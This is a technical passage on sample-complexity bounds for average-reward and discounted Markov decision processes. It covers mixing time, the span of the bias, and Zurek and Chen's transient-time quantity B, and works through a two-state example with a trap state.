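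When the values come from a simulator, the number of samples is of order

t²S(A + t)χ³/ε²,

up to logarithms, where t is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting state hardly matters. The part without χ is the cost of estimating one policy's action values to within ε, and a lower bound shows that it is necessary for this task. It contains up to three powers of t, much as the discounted bound contains three powers of 1/(1−γ). The reduction to discounting needs only one power of H because it can tolerate a discounted error as large as H.

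### When the span doesn't help

In the original two-state example, state 0 has value 0 and the process never returns from it, so the span is the value of state 1, which is 1/(1−γ(1−p)). For p = 0.1 and γ = 0.999, the span is 9.9, and the span bound is about a hundred times smaller than the third-power bound. For p = 0, the span is 1/(1−γ). Zurek and Chen's analysis of the plug-in method gives a bound for every discounted MDP, with the spans of the true and estimated optimal values in place of H. When those spans are 1/(1−γ), this bound becomes the third-power bound. The MDPs used to prove the lower bound also have large spans. At γ = 0.99, the hardest of them has a span of about 75 out of a possible 100.

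A small span of the bias isn't always enough either. Suppose the agent in state 1 has a second action that gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a new state where it receives 0.5 at every step forever. Staying gives a reward of 1 per step but eventually leads to the worthless state, so its long-run average is 0 for every positive p. The second action is therefore optimal for the average reward, and the bias of the optimal policy is zero in all three states. But the agent can't know that staying is a mistake until it has seen a transition to the worthless state, which takes about 1/p samples. Even with a perfect model, a discounted planner would stay unless its effective horizon exceeded about 1/p.

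This MDP isn't weakly communicating, because some of its states are traps. For such MDPs, Zurek and Chen add a quantity B, the longest expected time any policy can spend in states it will eventually leave for good. Replacing H with B + H in both the choice of γ and the number of samples gives a bound of SA(B + H)/ε² for the average reward. A matching lower bound shows that B is necessary. In the example, B is 1/p.

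When p is exactly 0, staying never takes the agent out of state 1, so B and the bound are both small. However, a learner can use this bound only if it knows in advance that B is small. After 1,000 samples without a departure, p could be 0, but it could also be 0.0005, which would produce such data 61% of the time. If p is 0.0005, B is 2,000 and staying forever is the wrong choice.
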